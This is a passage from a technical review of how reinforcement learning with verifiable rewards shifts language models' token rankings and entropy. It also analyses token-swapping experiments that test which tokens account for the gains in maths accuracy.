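As expected, substantially more of the RL model's greedy tokens had a very low base probability in the run with the 0.28 limit than in the run with 0.2. The 0.28 run also had a lower top-$k$ overlap with the base model for small $k$, so it rearranged the leading candidates more often.

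For larger $k$ the order reverses, and the run with the tighter limit has the smaller overlap. Some of its third-ranked tokens were much lower in the base model's ranking than those in the other run. At first sight, the tighter limit seems to have introduced the more unusual tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* suggests, as an explanation, that the tighter limit produces a very confident model. Suppose the RL model gives its first token a probability of 0.98 and its second 0.015. The rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.005, so a token can take third place with a probability of 0.001, even if the base model ranked it fortieth. The model hardly ever writes that token, so nobody would notice the change. Changes of rank in the tail of a distribution are mostly like this, and only promotions to first or second place show much about what RL has changed in practice.

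### Average rank shifts

Huan and colleagues instead compute the difference between each token's rank in the trained model that wrote it and its rank in the base model. For Qwen3-14B, the average difference was 0.98 after RL and 10.6 after SFT on answers without the long thinking mode.

The tenfold gap agrees with the other comparisons between RL and SFT. The value of 0.98 is harder to interpret, because an average doesn't show how many tokens moved. It would be close to 1 if nearly every token had moved from second to first place, or if one token in a thousand had a base rank of about 1,000 and the rest hadn't moved.

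In the examples that Huan and colleagues plot, the RL model's tokens shifted by fewer than ten places in rank, and only at a small number of positions. The SFT model had large shifts throughout its answers. The share of tokens within the base model's top three or five is more informative than the mean rank for comparing studies, because a single token with an extreme rank can't distort it.

### Which model wrote the text

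Akgül and colleagues scored text generated by the base model, while the other studies scored text generated by the RL model. When the models disagree on a token in base-generated text, the disagreement is recorded, but the answer continues with the base model's token. If the RL model would have written "But" and then checked its previous step, that check never appears, so any disagreements within it are not recorded.

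The RL model's preferred token might rank low in the base model more often in passages where a model checks its work. If the base model seldom checks its work, its predictions in those passages may be further from the RL model's. Scoring only base-written text would miss this, and scoring only RL-written text would miss differences in approaches that the RL model now avoids.

It isn't known how much this affects the ranks. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the KL divergences were distributed almost identically on both kinds of text, which suggests that the effect is modest. But a divergence can be equally large whether the promoted token came from rank 2 or rank 200. The DAPO model promoted tokens from lower ranks on RL-written text, but that study also used a larger model, harder problems and a different selection of positions. Measuring the ranks for the same pair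 of models on both kinds of text would separate the effect of the text from those other differences.

### Tokens and strategies

Even a complete table of ranks would only describe tokens, while the sharpening view is about abilities. A token the base model ranks highly can still begin a line of reasoning that is unfamiliar to it. For example, "Let" is a likely way to begin a geometry solution, but it may introduce a standard theorem or a choice of coordinates that the base model rarely gets right. Conversely, a token the base model ranks 50th may only change how the final answer is laid out.

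Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, compare strategies directly. They gave models a short round of SFT to fix the answer format, then trained them with PPO. One task was a number game in which the model adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target, for instance 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. The other tasks were long arithmetic expressions and difficult competition-style problems. For the number game and the competition problems, they used DeepSeek V3 to group the solutions into patterns by keywords and logical structure. For the arithmetic, they used fixed rules.

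Chen and colleagues then measured how often the model used each pattern before and after RL, and how often the pattern led to a correct answer. To measure the success rate, they gave the model the beginning of a solution the base model had written using that pattern and let it finish. In the number game, the base model mostly used three patterns. RL shifted its answers from a less accurate pattern to the most accurate one, while each pattern's success rate stayed nearly the same, so the gain came almost entirely from choosing better patterns. On the other tasks, the model also shifted towards more accurate patterns, but Chen and colleagues say only that success rates "sometimes" stay stable, so RL may also have made the model better at carrying out the patterns.

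This is better evidence for selection than a token rank, but it has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues drew up the list of patterns from the base model's solutions. A strategy that appeared only after RL would have had no category, so it would probably have been placed in the nearest existing one. They also acknowledge that the patterns a language model identifies need further validation.

The later version of the study, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), adds a token-level analysis, which *Sparse but Critical* describes as based on rank shifts. The analysis finds that RL mainly optimises a sparse subset of critical tokens, and that these changes alter how often the model uses each reasoning pattern. On this account, a promoted token matters because of the strategy it leads to, and its rank in the base model indicates how accessible that strategy already was.

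### Whether the rare promotions matter

Most promoted tokens were already plausible under the base model, but accuracy could still depend on the few that weren't. *Sparse but Critical* notes that substantial promotions of low-probability tokens are more frequent in the stronger models and may contribute meaningfully to the improvement. The DAPO model, which has such promotions, is much more accurate on AIME 2024 than SimpleRL, which has almost none.

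A small percentage also adds up over a long answer. In the token-swapping experiment with the DAPO model, an average of 410 positions per answer exceeded the divergence threshold. At 5% of the DAPO model's high-divergence positions, the token was one to which the base model gave a probability below 0.01. At that rate, each answer would contain about twenty such tokens. This estimate is rough because the experiment used a slightly lower threshold and text written mostly by the base model. But twenty unlikely choices would be enough to introduce a step that the base model almost never takes.

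Akgül and colleagues' results show a similar association. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.6% before RL, 65.6% after training with GRPO, and 73.2% after training with PPO. The PPO model also had about ten times as many shifted positions as the GRPO model.

Neither comparison shows that the unlikely tokens caused the higher accuracy. The PPO model also had nearly four times as many reranked positions, and it trained on 57,000 problems, while the GRPO model trained on about 8,000. A model that has moved further from its base will tend to have more changes of every kind, whether or not they help. A direct test would let the RL model write its answers as usual, reverse only the promotions of tokens that the base model gave a probability below 0.01, and compare the loss in accuracy with the effect of reversing an equal number of promotions of tokens that the base model ranked second.

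## Whether the changed positions are the ones where the base model was uncertain

A prediction is easiest to reverse when the base model's top two candidate tokens are almost tied, so one would expect RLVR to change predictions mostly where the base model was uncertain. Work on this question often conflates three claims: that changed positions tend to be uncertain, that uncertain positions tend to change, and that the reasoning branches at uncertain positions. Each can be true without the others. For example, if RLVR changed 2% of positions, all of them could be among the most uncertain 20%, and 90% of those uncertain positions would still be unchanged.

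### Where entropy is high

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at temperature 1 and computed the token entropy at more than a million positions. At 50.64% of them, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, which means the top token had a probability of more than 99.8%. At 20% of them, it was above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a 60:40 choice between two tokens, and the team used this value as its threshold for forking tokens. The base entropy in the "So"/"But" example, 0.943, is well above that threshold.

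The team then averaged the entropy for each token that appeared more than 100 times. Words that connect parts of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", had the highest averages, along with words that introduce an assumption or definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions had the lowest. This resembles the contrast that *Sparse but Critical* found between high- and low-divergence positions.

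These measurements come from Qwen3-8B in its "thinking" mode, so they describe a model that had already learned to reason at length. The team used another model to examine whether a base model is uncertain at the same positions.

### Changing the temperature only at forking tokens

To test whether high-entropy positions work as forks, Wang and colleagues used one sampling temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. They held one temperature at 1 while varying the other.

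Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy on AIME far more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at other tokens gave much worse results and could make the model write nonsense.

Part of this contrast follows from how the groups are defined. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9987 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.0013. A temperature of 2 raises the alternative to about 0.035, so the model would write a wrong digit or a broken word at about one in thirty such positions. Where two tokens are split 60:40, the same temperature only changes the split to about 55:45. Any text with long predictable stretches would show this effect, even if its uncertain positions had nothing to do with reasoning.

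The loss of accuracy at low temperatures is more informative. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 60:40 split between two tokens into 69:31, so the model follows its first choice more often. This made the answers worse, which suggests that variety at forking tokens is useful. The test doesn't show whether variety might help because the model tries different approaches or just because it repeats itself less.

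### Entropy before and after training

Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO for 1,360 steps and compared the result with the base model. The final model wrote 16 answers to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. The team then ran the base model and several checkpoints over these answers and marked the 20% of positions where each model had the highest entropy.

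The base model and the final model shared 86.67% of these positions. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 20%. Put another way, positions amounting to 2.7% of the text left the top fifth during training, and equally many entered it. The team describes the overlap as falling gradually, but most of the drop came in two steps:

| Training step | Overlap with the base model's top 20% |
|---|---|
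| 16 | 98.92% |
| 112 | 98.70% |
| 160 | 93.04% |
| 800 | 93.03% |
| 864 | 87.45% |
| 1360 | 86.67% |

A high overlap means that RLVR mostly preserves the base model's pattern of certainty and uncertainty. It doesn't show where the predictions changed, because a prediction can change while the entropy stays the same. For example, if training changed the probabilities of "So", "But" and "Now" from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the greedy token would change from "So" to "But" and the entropy would not change.

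The team also grouped positions into bands by their entropy in the base model and averaged the change in entropy in each band. Entropy rose more in the higher bands, so the team concludes that RLVR mainly adjusts the entropy of positions that were already uncertain. One sentence in the paper contradicts this by describing the fluctuations during training as shrinking towards the highest percentiles, but it is probably a mistake. This result motivated the team's better-known experiment, in which they trained models on forking tokens alone.

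Whether entropy rises or falls depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO's looser clipping limit of 0.28. *Sparse but Critical* compared two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the RL model's entropy at high-divergence positions was higher with the 0.28 limit and mostly low with the standard limit of 0.2.

### How uncertain the changed positions were

Akgül and colleagues tested the link between entropy and change more directly. For their four pairs of models, they compared the base model's average entropy at reranked positions with its average at unchanged positions. Reranked positions are those where the RL model prefers a token that was in the base model's top five but was not its first choice.

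| Base model | RL algorithm | Entropy at reranked positions relative to unchanged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 7.58 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 8.27 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 9.41 times |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 12.63 times |

(The paper's text gives the range as 5–12 times, which doesn't quite match its own table.)

The greedy token is easier to change where the base model was uncertain, so the large ratios don't show that RLVR specifically affects those positions. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, reversing their order takes a shift of just over 0.05 from the first to the second. At 0.99 and 0.01, it takes a shift of almost 0.5. Random noise in the network's weights would probably also reverse near-ties first. Attributing the pattern to RLVR would require comparing RLVR with other ways of changing the model.

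*Sparse but Critical* compares the DAPO model with a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In both, high-divergence positions were concentrated where the base model's entropy was high, and the concentration was stronger in the SFT model. The paper cautions that the base model may simply be more uncertain on text in the SFT model's style. Even so, the concentration of changes at uncertain positions is not unique to reinforcement learning.

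### Predicting the changed positions from the base model

If changes follow uncertainty closely, the base model's output alone should be enough to predict them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B. The base model generated 16 answers to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, and the RL model scored the same text. The team marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models and tried to predict them from features of the base model's output.

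The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-KL position gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other position. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four measures of the base model's confidence each reached 0.94–0.96: the entropy, the probability of the top token, the margin between the top two tokens, and the log-probability of the token it sampled. A classifier combined these four with the sampled token's rank and its position in the answer. Trained on separate problems, it reached 0.969 for 2024 and 0.980 for 2025.

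A token's relative position in the answer barely predicted whether it changed, with an AUROC of 0.55–0.57. This is compatible with the early peak in average divergence because the opening contains only a small share of the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on what counts as a changed position. They tried three definitions:

| Positions counted as changed | Problems | AUROC from the base model's confidence |
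|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the largest KL divergence | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.94–0.96 |
| RL model's greedy token differs from the token the base model sampled | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.993 |
| The 10% with the lowest $\Delta \log p$ | 1,324 MATH problems | 0.63 |
| The 10% with the largest KL divergence | The same MATH problems | 0.95 |

The score of 0.993 largely follows from how this definition counts changes. If training had changed nothing, both models might give "So" 0.50 and "But" 0.40. If the base model then sampled "But", the position would count as changed, because the RL model's greedy token is "So". The confidence measure that scored 0.993 is the probability of the sampled token, and a low value nearly guarantees that the RL model's greedy token is a different one.

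The definition based on $\Delta \log p$, the change in the sampled token's log-probability, has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these changes are positive, so the lowest 10% is a noisy selection. The measure also depends partly on chance, because it uses only the token that happened to be sampled. In the "So"/"But" example, $\Delta \log p$ is negative if the base model sampled "So" and positive if it sampled "But", so the same position could count as changed in one answer and unchanged in another.

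KL divergence avoids both problems because it depends only on the two distributions. However, taking the largest 10% always selects one position in ten, even if training hardly changed the model. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the two models' tokens in one answer, the greedy tokens differed at about 4% of positions. If that rate is similar on text written by the base model, training left the greedy token unchanged at most of the "high-KL" positions.

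The results are still good evidence that the base model's confidence indicates where its predictions will shift, but confidence doesn't indicate which token the RL model will prefer there. Zhang and colleagues consider choosing the token the harder part, and their attempts to do it without the RL model failed.

### Confident predictions that RLVR overrides

The link between change and uncertainty is weaker for some RL models. *Sparse but Critical* compares the base model's entropy at positions with a JS divergence above and below 0.1. For SimpleRL, the high-divergence positions are mostly ones where the base model was uncertain. For the DAPO model, they cover a broad range of entropies, including positions where the base model was confident.

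These overrides can't be tiny shifts. The study truncates the distributions, so the divergence is zero wherever both models give the same token a probability of at least 0.7. If the divergence is high at a position where the base model gave one token 0.95, the RL model must have lowered that token's probability below 0.7, possibly making another token the most likely.

The two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that the clipping limit is one cause. A larger share of high-divergence positions had low base entropy with the 0.28 limit than with the 0.2 limit. This makes sense because when the base model is confident, every alternative token starts with a low probability, and the tighter limit restricts low-probability tokens most.

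This doesn't obviously fit with the high AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their model was trained with GRPO, so it may resemble SimpleRL more than the DAPO model. They also scored text written by the base model, while *Sparse but Critical* scored text written by the RL model, and the RL model's text may contain more passages where the base model confidently predicts something else. An AUROC of 0.95 also allows some exceptions, and a few per hundred changed positions could amount to several tokens per answer.

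We could tell which explanation is right by running Zhang and colleagues' predictor on a model trained with clip-higher, using both kinds of text. For now, the claim that the base model tends to be uncertain at changed positions is well supported for GRPO models but only partly true for DAPO models.

### How many uncertain positions change

There is much less support for the converse claim that uncertain positions tend to change. Akgül and colleagues found that the greedy token changed at between 1.0% and 4.1% of positions. Even if every change fell on a forking token, defined as one of the most uncertain 20% of tokens, only about 5–20% of forking tokens would have changed.

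A stricter threshold for uncertainty doesn't remove the gap. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Akgül and colleagues report that about 5.2% of tokens have an entropy above 1.4, while the greedy token changed at about 2.1% of positions. At most around 40% of these very uncertain positions can have a new greedy token. (This is a rough limit, since the two percentages may come from different sets of answers.)

The share is higher by measures that count changes in probability, because a probability can change without altering the greedy token. Zhang and colleagues set their classifier to find 90% of the high-KL positions, meaning the 10% of positions with the largest KL. At that setting, 54% of the positions it selected on the 2024 problems were high-KL, and 62% on the 2025 problems. In 1,000 tokens from the 2024 answers, it would select about 167 positions, of which 90 would be among the 100 with the largest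 KL and 77 would not.

The share of uncertain positions that could have changed is even smaller for SimpleRL. Fewer than 2% of all positions in its answers had a divergence that wasn't close to zero, so even if all of these were in the most uncertain fifth, at least 90% of that fifth stayed nearly the same. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that the DAPO model's low-divergence positions are mostly confident, but that a noticeable share have high entropy.

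One likely reason is that many uncertain choices don't affect whether the final answer is correct. If the base model begins a sentence with "So" half the time and "Thus" the other half, and the two lead to correct answers equally often, then neither word earns more reward on average. The updates from different answers roughly cancel, and the position stays uncertain.

### Whether reasoning branches at uncertain positions

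High entropy means that the model could write several different tokens, but it doesn't show whether they lead to different solutions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tests this by cutting answers off partway and having the model finish them several times. It compares cuts at the tenth of positions with the largest jumps in entropy to cuts at the tenth with the smallest. After cuts at the largest jumps, the continuations differed more in wording and reached more distinct final answers. There were 0.63 distinct answers per continuation, about 1.36 times the figure for cuts at the smallest jumps.

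This directly supports branching, though the difference is moderate. The ratio implies a figure of about 0.46 for cuts at the smallest jumps, so the model often reached different answers from those positions too, probably because the continuation passes through many later forks whatever happens at the cut. The experiment shows that large jumps in entropy are better places to branch on average, but not that most of them are decisions.

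*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies "planning tokens" by their function, which is to set the strategy of a solution. It finds that most planning tokens are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. The other high-entropy tokens often reflect variation in phrasing or in how the model carries out a calculation.

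Some of that asymmetry arises because planning tokens are rare. If they made up 2% of an answer, they could be at most 7% of the tokens in the top 30% by entropy. A token can also matter without stating a plan, such as when it begins a calculation that the model often gets wrong. The figure is therefore better evidence that few uncertain tokens are explicit plans than that the others have no effect.

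Layout also produces uncertainty. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured entropy in four reasoning models' wrong answers to AIME problems and found it consistently high right after a paragraph break. Breaks make up 2–3% of positions, but 18–35% of the most uncertain 5% of positions lie within two tokens of one. The five positions around each break add up to as much as 10–15% of the text, so the concentration is smaller than it sounds. The paper calls every paragraph break a forking point. A new paragraph is a natural place to change approach, but "Now", "Next" and "So" may also be equally suitable openings for the same step.

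*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) argues that high entropy doesn't always mark a position where the choice of token matters. A position can have high entropy because the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's", even though the two continuations mean nearly the same thing. The paper therefore uses entropy only to select candidate positions. It then substitutes another token at each candidate, lets the model continue, and counts the position as a fork only if the substitution affects what follows.

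A reader can't reliably tell from the words alone which token choices matter, so substituting tokens is a better test. *Sparse but Critical* replaced an RL model's tokens with the base model's, and accuracy fell even though many of the replacements looked interchangeable with the originals.

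## Swapping tokens between the two models during generation

Swapping tokens between the two models during generation tests whether their differences affect the answer, because the rest of the text is generated from the changed token onward. Scoring a finished answer with both models can't test this, since the answer stays the same.

### How cross-sampling works

*Sparse but Critical* calls its version of this test cross-sampling. A primary model writes most of the answer, and an intervention model supplies some of the tokens. At each position, the procedure is:

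1. Give both models the text so far and compute the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence exceeds a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$, sample the next token from the intervention model.
3. Otherwise, sample it from the primary model.
4. Add the token to the text and repeat until the answer ends or reaches 8,000 tokens.

In forward cross-sampling, the base model is the primary model and the RL model intervenes. This tests whether a few of the RL model's tokens are enough to raise the base model's accuracy. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the roles to test whether a few of the base model's tokens are enough to lower the RL model's accuracy.

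The "So"/"But" position has a JS divergence of 0.247 after truncation at top-p 0.7, above every threshold the team used (0.002 to 0.1). In the forward direction, the token would therefore come from the RL model, which always writes "But" after truncation. The base model would then continue from "But".

The base model would have written "But" anyway 44% of the time, and in those cases the swap changes nothing. The team calls this an identity swap. About 30% to 50% of the swaps in its experiments were identity swaps, so the team also reports "effective" counts that leave them out.

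The team also limits the number of swaps per answer. With a budget of $k$, the primary model writes everything after the $k$th swap by itself, even where the divergence is high. To measure accuracy at many budgets, the team stops swapping after a given number of swaps, lets the primary model finish the answer, and scores it. The team then discards that ending and resumes swapping from where it stopped.

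### Recovering and erasing the gain in accuracy

The results for Qwen2.5-32B are below. The token counts are averages per answer and leave out identity swaps.

| Problems | RL model | Direction | Share of tokens swapped | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
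| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 6.47% | 230 | about 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | below 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, 38 tokens from SimpleRL were enough to triple the base model's accuracy, and 29 tokens from the base model were enough to undo SimpleRL's gain. The DAPO model needed more swaps in both directions. Improving the base model took seven times as many tokens from DAPO as from SimpleRL, but only twice the share of each answer's tokens, because the answers mixed with DAPO were much longer. Small differences between the rows mean little because the thresholds varied between experiments.

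On AIME 2025, the mixed answers were slightly more accurate than the RL models' own, scoring above 14% against 12.7% for SimpleRL and above 33% against 32% for DAPO. The paper suggests that a mixture may avoid some of the RL model's failures. But the test has only 30 problems with 32 answers each, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points is about 12 more correct answers out of 960. Chance could produce that, especially if one picks the number of swaps with the best accuracy. Chance could also explain the results in the reverse direction that fell slightly below the base model's level.

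Mistral-Small-24B with SimpleRL showed the same pattern in both directions on AIME 2024, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen models.

As a control, the team inserted tokens from the DAPO model at random positions, and the base model's accuracy rose only slowly. This rules out the explanation that accuracy improves simply because the RL model writes a certain share of the text. However, the two models agree at most positions, so a random swap usually leaves the token unchanged. A stricter control would place a small number of swaps at random among the high-divergence positions, to test whether those with the largest divergences matter more than the others.

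Lowering a model's accuracy is easier than raising it, since one wrong digit can spoil a solution. The reverse results are still informative because most of the tokens the base model inserted were plausible, and many looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced. The paper concludes that a model's reasoning can depend on choices that make no difference to a human reader. Alternatively, a few swaps may have done all the damage. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it made all the swaps in an answer together.

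The forward results are also weaker evidence of the base model's ability than they may seem. The paper argues that RL steers the base model towards solutions it could already reach, and the base model did generate more than 90% of the tokens, including most of the routine calculation. But the DAPO model chose about one token in thirteen, which could be enough to help the base model a lot.

### How accuracy changes with the number of swaps

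As the budget increased, accuracy rose steadily in the forward direction and fell almost steadily in the reverse direction, with no sudden jump in either. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, although the primary model generated everything that followed.

The team concludes that the gain is spread over many decision points, each of which helps a little on average. But the curves average over many answers, so they would also be smooth if each answer depended on a single decisive token. If that token were the 5th swap in one answer, the 30th in another and the 100th in a third, each answer would change abruptly from wrong to right, but at a different budget, so the average would rise gradually. Plotting a separate curve for each answer, with many continuations sampled at each budget, would distinguish between the two explanations.

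The effect of the first few swaps doesn't depend on this. Once the swap budget runs out, the base model generates the remaining tokens alone, so any improvement must come from how it continues the changed text. For at least some problems, the base model can finish a solution correctly if another model supplies a few early tokens.

### When swapping must reproduce the other model

Akgül and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MATH-500 with the four pairs of models whose base ranks they had measured. The base model wrote each answer with greedy decoding. Wherever the RL model's greedy token was different, they used that token instead and continued from there. This method, which they call an oracle intervention, matched the RL model's accuracy exactly for all four pairs. They conclude that the RL model's entire advantage comes from 1–4% of its tokens.

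The accuracies had to match exactly because the procedure reproduces the RL model's greedy answer token for token. Both models start from the same problem, and the experiment keeps the base model's greedy token if it matches the RL model's and otherwise inserts the RL model's token. The text therefore matches the RL model's own answer after the first token, and the same argument applies to every later token.

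Any model with the same vocabulary, however it was trained, could take the RL model's place, and the procedure would reproduce its answers too, perhaps after changing half the tokens. The match in accuracy is therefore not evidence about RL. The experiment does measure the number of swaps, which is another indication of how rarely the two models disagree.

Akgül and colleagues report that the share of swapped tokens equals the share of changed greedy tokens they had measured earlier. They took the earlier measurements on text that the base model wrote, but the corrected text is identical to the RL model's. If they counted the two shares separately, the models disagree about equally often on both kinds of text.

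As a control, Akgül and colleagues inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. This control is weak because a random choice among ranks 2 to 20 has an average rank of 11, while the RL model's tokens had an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4. Most of the random tokens were probably much less suitable continuations than the RL model's.

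Always inserting the base model's second choice would be a more interesting control. For Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, at least 86% of the tokens the RL model changed were the base model's second choices, so this rule would usually insert the same token as the RL model. The RL model's main contribution at these positions is ruling out the base model's first choice, since the replacement is usually predictable from the base model's own ranking.

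### Swapping only where the base model is uncertain

In a second experiment, Akgül and colleagues inserted the RL model's greedy token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats, the entropy of a choice among about 3.3 equally likely tokens. The entropy at the "So"/"But" position is 0.943 nats, so the base model would keep "So" there even though the RL model ranks "But" first. The corrected answer can therefore differ from the RL model's own, which means the experiment's result isn't guaranteed in advance.

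This entropy-gated version changed 1.2–8.3% of tokens. It matched the RL model's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and came close for the same model with PPO. For the other two pairs, it improved substantially on the base model. Correcting only the disagreements where the base model was very uncertain recovered much or all of the gain, so many disagreements at more confident positions probably had little effect on accuracy.

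The base model's entropy determines only where to insert a token, and the RL model still supplies the token. At many uncertain positions the RL model keeps the base model's first choice, and a method without access to the RL model would need another way to identify those positions. The result also comes from greedy decoding on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, so confident mistakes may matter more on harder problems.

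### What is guaranteed in cross-sampling

Cross-sampling has a similar built-in limit. As the threshold approaches zero, the intervention model supplies the token wherever the two distributions differ at all, so the mixed answers become the intervention model's answers. *Sparse but Critical* proves a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence for the threshold:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{int}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

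Here $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{int}}$ are the probabilities of whole answers under the mixed procedure and the intervention model, and $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. The proof uses the fact that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. The divergence is zero at swapped positions, because the token comes from the intervention model, and at most $\varepsilon$ at every other position.

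At realistic thresholds, the bound guarantees very little. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 1,000 positions without a swap, it allows a divergence of 30 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, two procedures whose answers have a KL divergence of $D$ can't differ in accuracy by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$, so $D$ would have to be at most 0.02 to guarantee that the accuracies are within 10 percentage points.

In practice, the mixed procedure is much closer to the intervention model than the bound requires. According to the paper, the average divergence at positions without a swap is typically far below the threshold. The top-p limit also makes both models generate the same token with certainty wherever they share a confident first choice, as in the greedy oracle. Some of the forward recovery therefore results from the procedure itself, especially for Mistral, where the forward threshold was only 0.002.

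The recovery is still evidence that the gain does not come mainly from the small differences that cross-sampling ignores. If RL had improved accuracy through hundreds of slight shifts in probability, each too small to trigger a swap, swapping tokens only above the threshold would have recovered little of the gain.

Limiting the number of swaps keeps the result from being built into the procedure. With a limit of ten, the base model writes every token after the tenth swap, even at positions where the two models' predictions differ sharply. The procedure doesn't force these answers to resemble the RL model's, so an improvement with few swaps is direct evidence that the swapped tokens matter. Once the limit exceeds the number of high-divergence positions, it no longer has any effect, and the result is again partly built in.

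### Replacing tokens where the greedy choices differ

Zhang and colleagues use a rule called RL-REPLACE, which has no threshold. At each position, they compare the two models' greedy tokens and use the RL model's token if they differ. Otherwise, the base model samples a token as usual, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

With greedy decoding, this rule would be the same as the oracle of Akgül and colleagues, but with sampling the two can differ. Suppose training raised the probability of "So" from 0.55 to 0.95, with "But" as the only alternative. "So" is the greedy token in both models, so the base model writes the next token. At these settings, it still writes "But" about 42% of the time, whereas the RL model never would. RL-REPLACE therefore leaves out any benefit from raising the probability of a token that the base model already ranked first.

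The main test used Qwen3-4B and a version trained with GRPO, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with 16 answers each. Zhang and colleagues had removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. They measure success by the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{pass@1}(\text{method}) - \text{pass@1}(\text{base})}{\text{pass@1}(\text{RL}) - \text{pass@1}(\text{base})}$$

They also tested three pairs of models on MATH-500, all trained with the same recipe:

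| Base model | Problems | Base | RL-REPLACE | RL model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.00% | 18.44% | 19.32% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.10% | 85.25% | 84.37% | 106.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 75.98% | 87.74% | 89.26% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.15% | 57.50% | 59.27% | 86.5% |

On AIME, taking about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, from the RL model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the problems to get a 95% interval of 77.0% to 108.6%, so the data are compatible with anything from losing almost a quarter of the gain to recovering all of it.

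The improvement was spread across many problems. RL-REPLACE succeeded more often than the base model on 47 of the 120 problems and less often on four. The recovery rate was between 85% and 100% for each of the four years, and an earlier independent run gave 90.1% for 2024 and 86.6% for 2025.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a large part of this gain came from committing to a token instead of sampling one. They started each answer with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, and then inserted the base model's own greedy token at every later disagreement. This reached 14.74%, compared with 18.44% for RL-REPLACE, which also begins every answer with "Alright". The opening word alone accounts for about a third of the RL gain, so committing to the base model's top choices adds little. The tokens that the RL model selects later in the answer contribute more.

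The replacements also made the answers longer. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens, compared with 6,217 with replacements and 6,504 for the RL model. About 96% of the tokens in the answers with replacements came from the base model, so it generated most of the extra text. The added length may be partly because the replacement rule also applies to the token that ends an answer. If that token is the base model's top choice but not the RL model's, the RL model's token replaces it and the answer continues.

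The RL model supplied a smaller share of the tokens in correct answers (3.96%) than in wrong ones (4.67%). This may be because the base model is uncertain more often on harder problems, which creates more positions where the RL model could choose a different token.

### Which tokens the RL model replaced

To see what the replacements were, Zhang and colleagues examined 19 problems that the base model failed on all 16 attempts and RL-REPLACE solved at least once. The 38 successful answers contain 9,099 replacements that changed the text:

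| Type of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary content words, mostly changes of wording | 74.7% |
| Formula markup, added or removed | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns, added or removed | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" or "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re" | 0.5% |

The words that people associate with reasoning models make up only a few percent of the replacements. Across all 1,920 answers, "So" became "Wait" 872 times, out of nearly half a million replacements. "Perhaps" became "Maybe" 1,309 times, a change that is unlikely to have helped solve any problems. There are 83,710 different pairs of old and new tokens, and the 100 most frequent pairs cover only 16.9% of all replacements, so no short list of substitutions describes what the RL model does.

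Replacements were most frequent in the first tenth of an answer, where they made up 6.0% of tokens. Their share fell to 3.1% in the eighth tenth, then rose to 3.8% in the last. The average divergence in *Sparse but Critical* follows the same pattern. Half of the replacements came after the first 40% of the answer.

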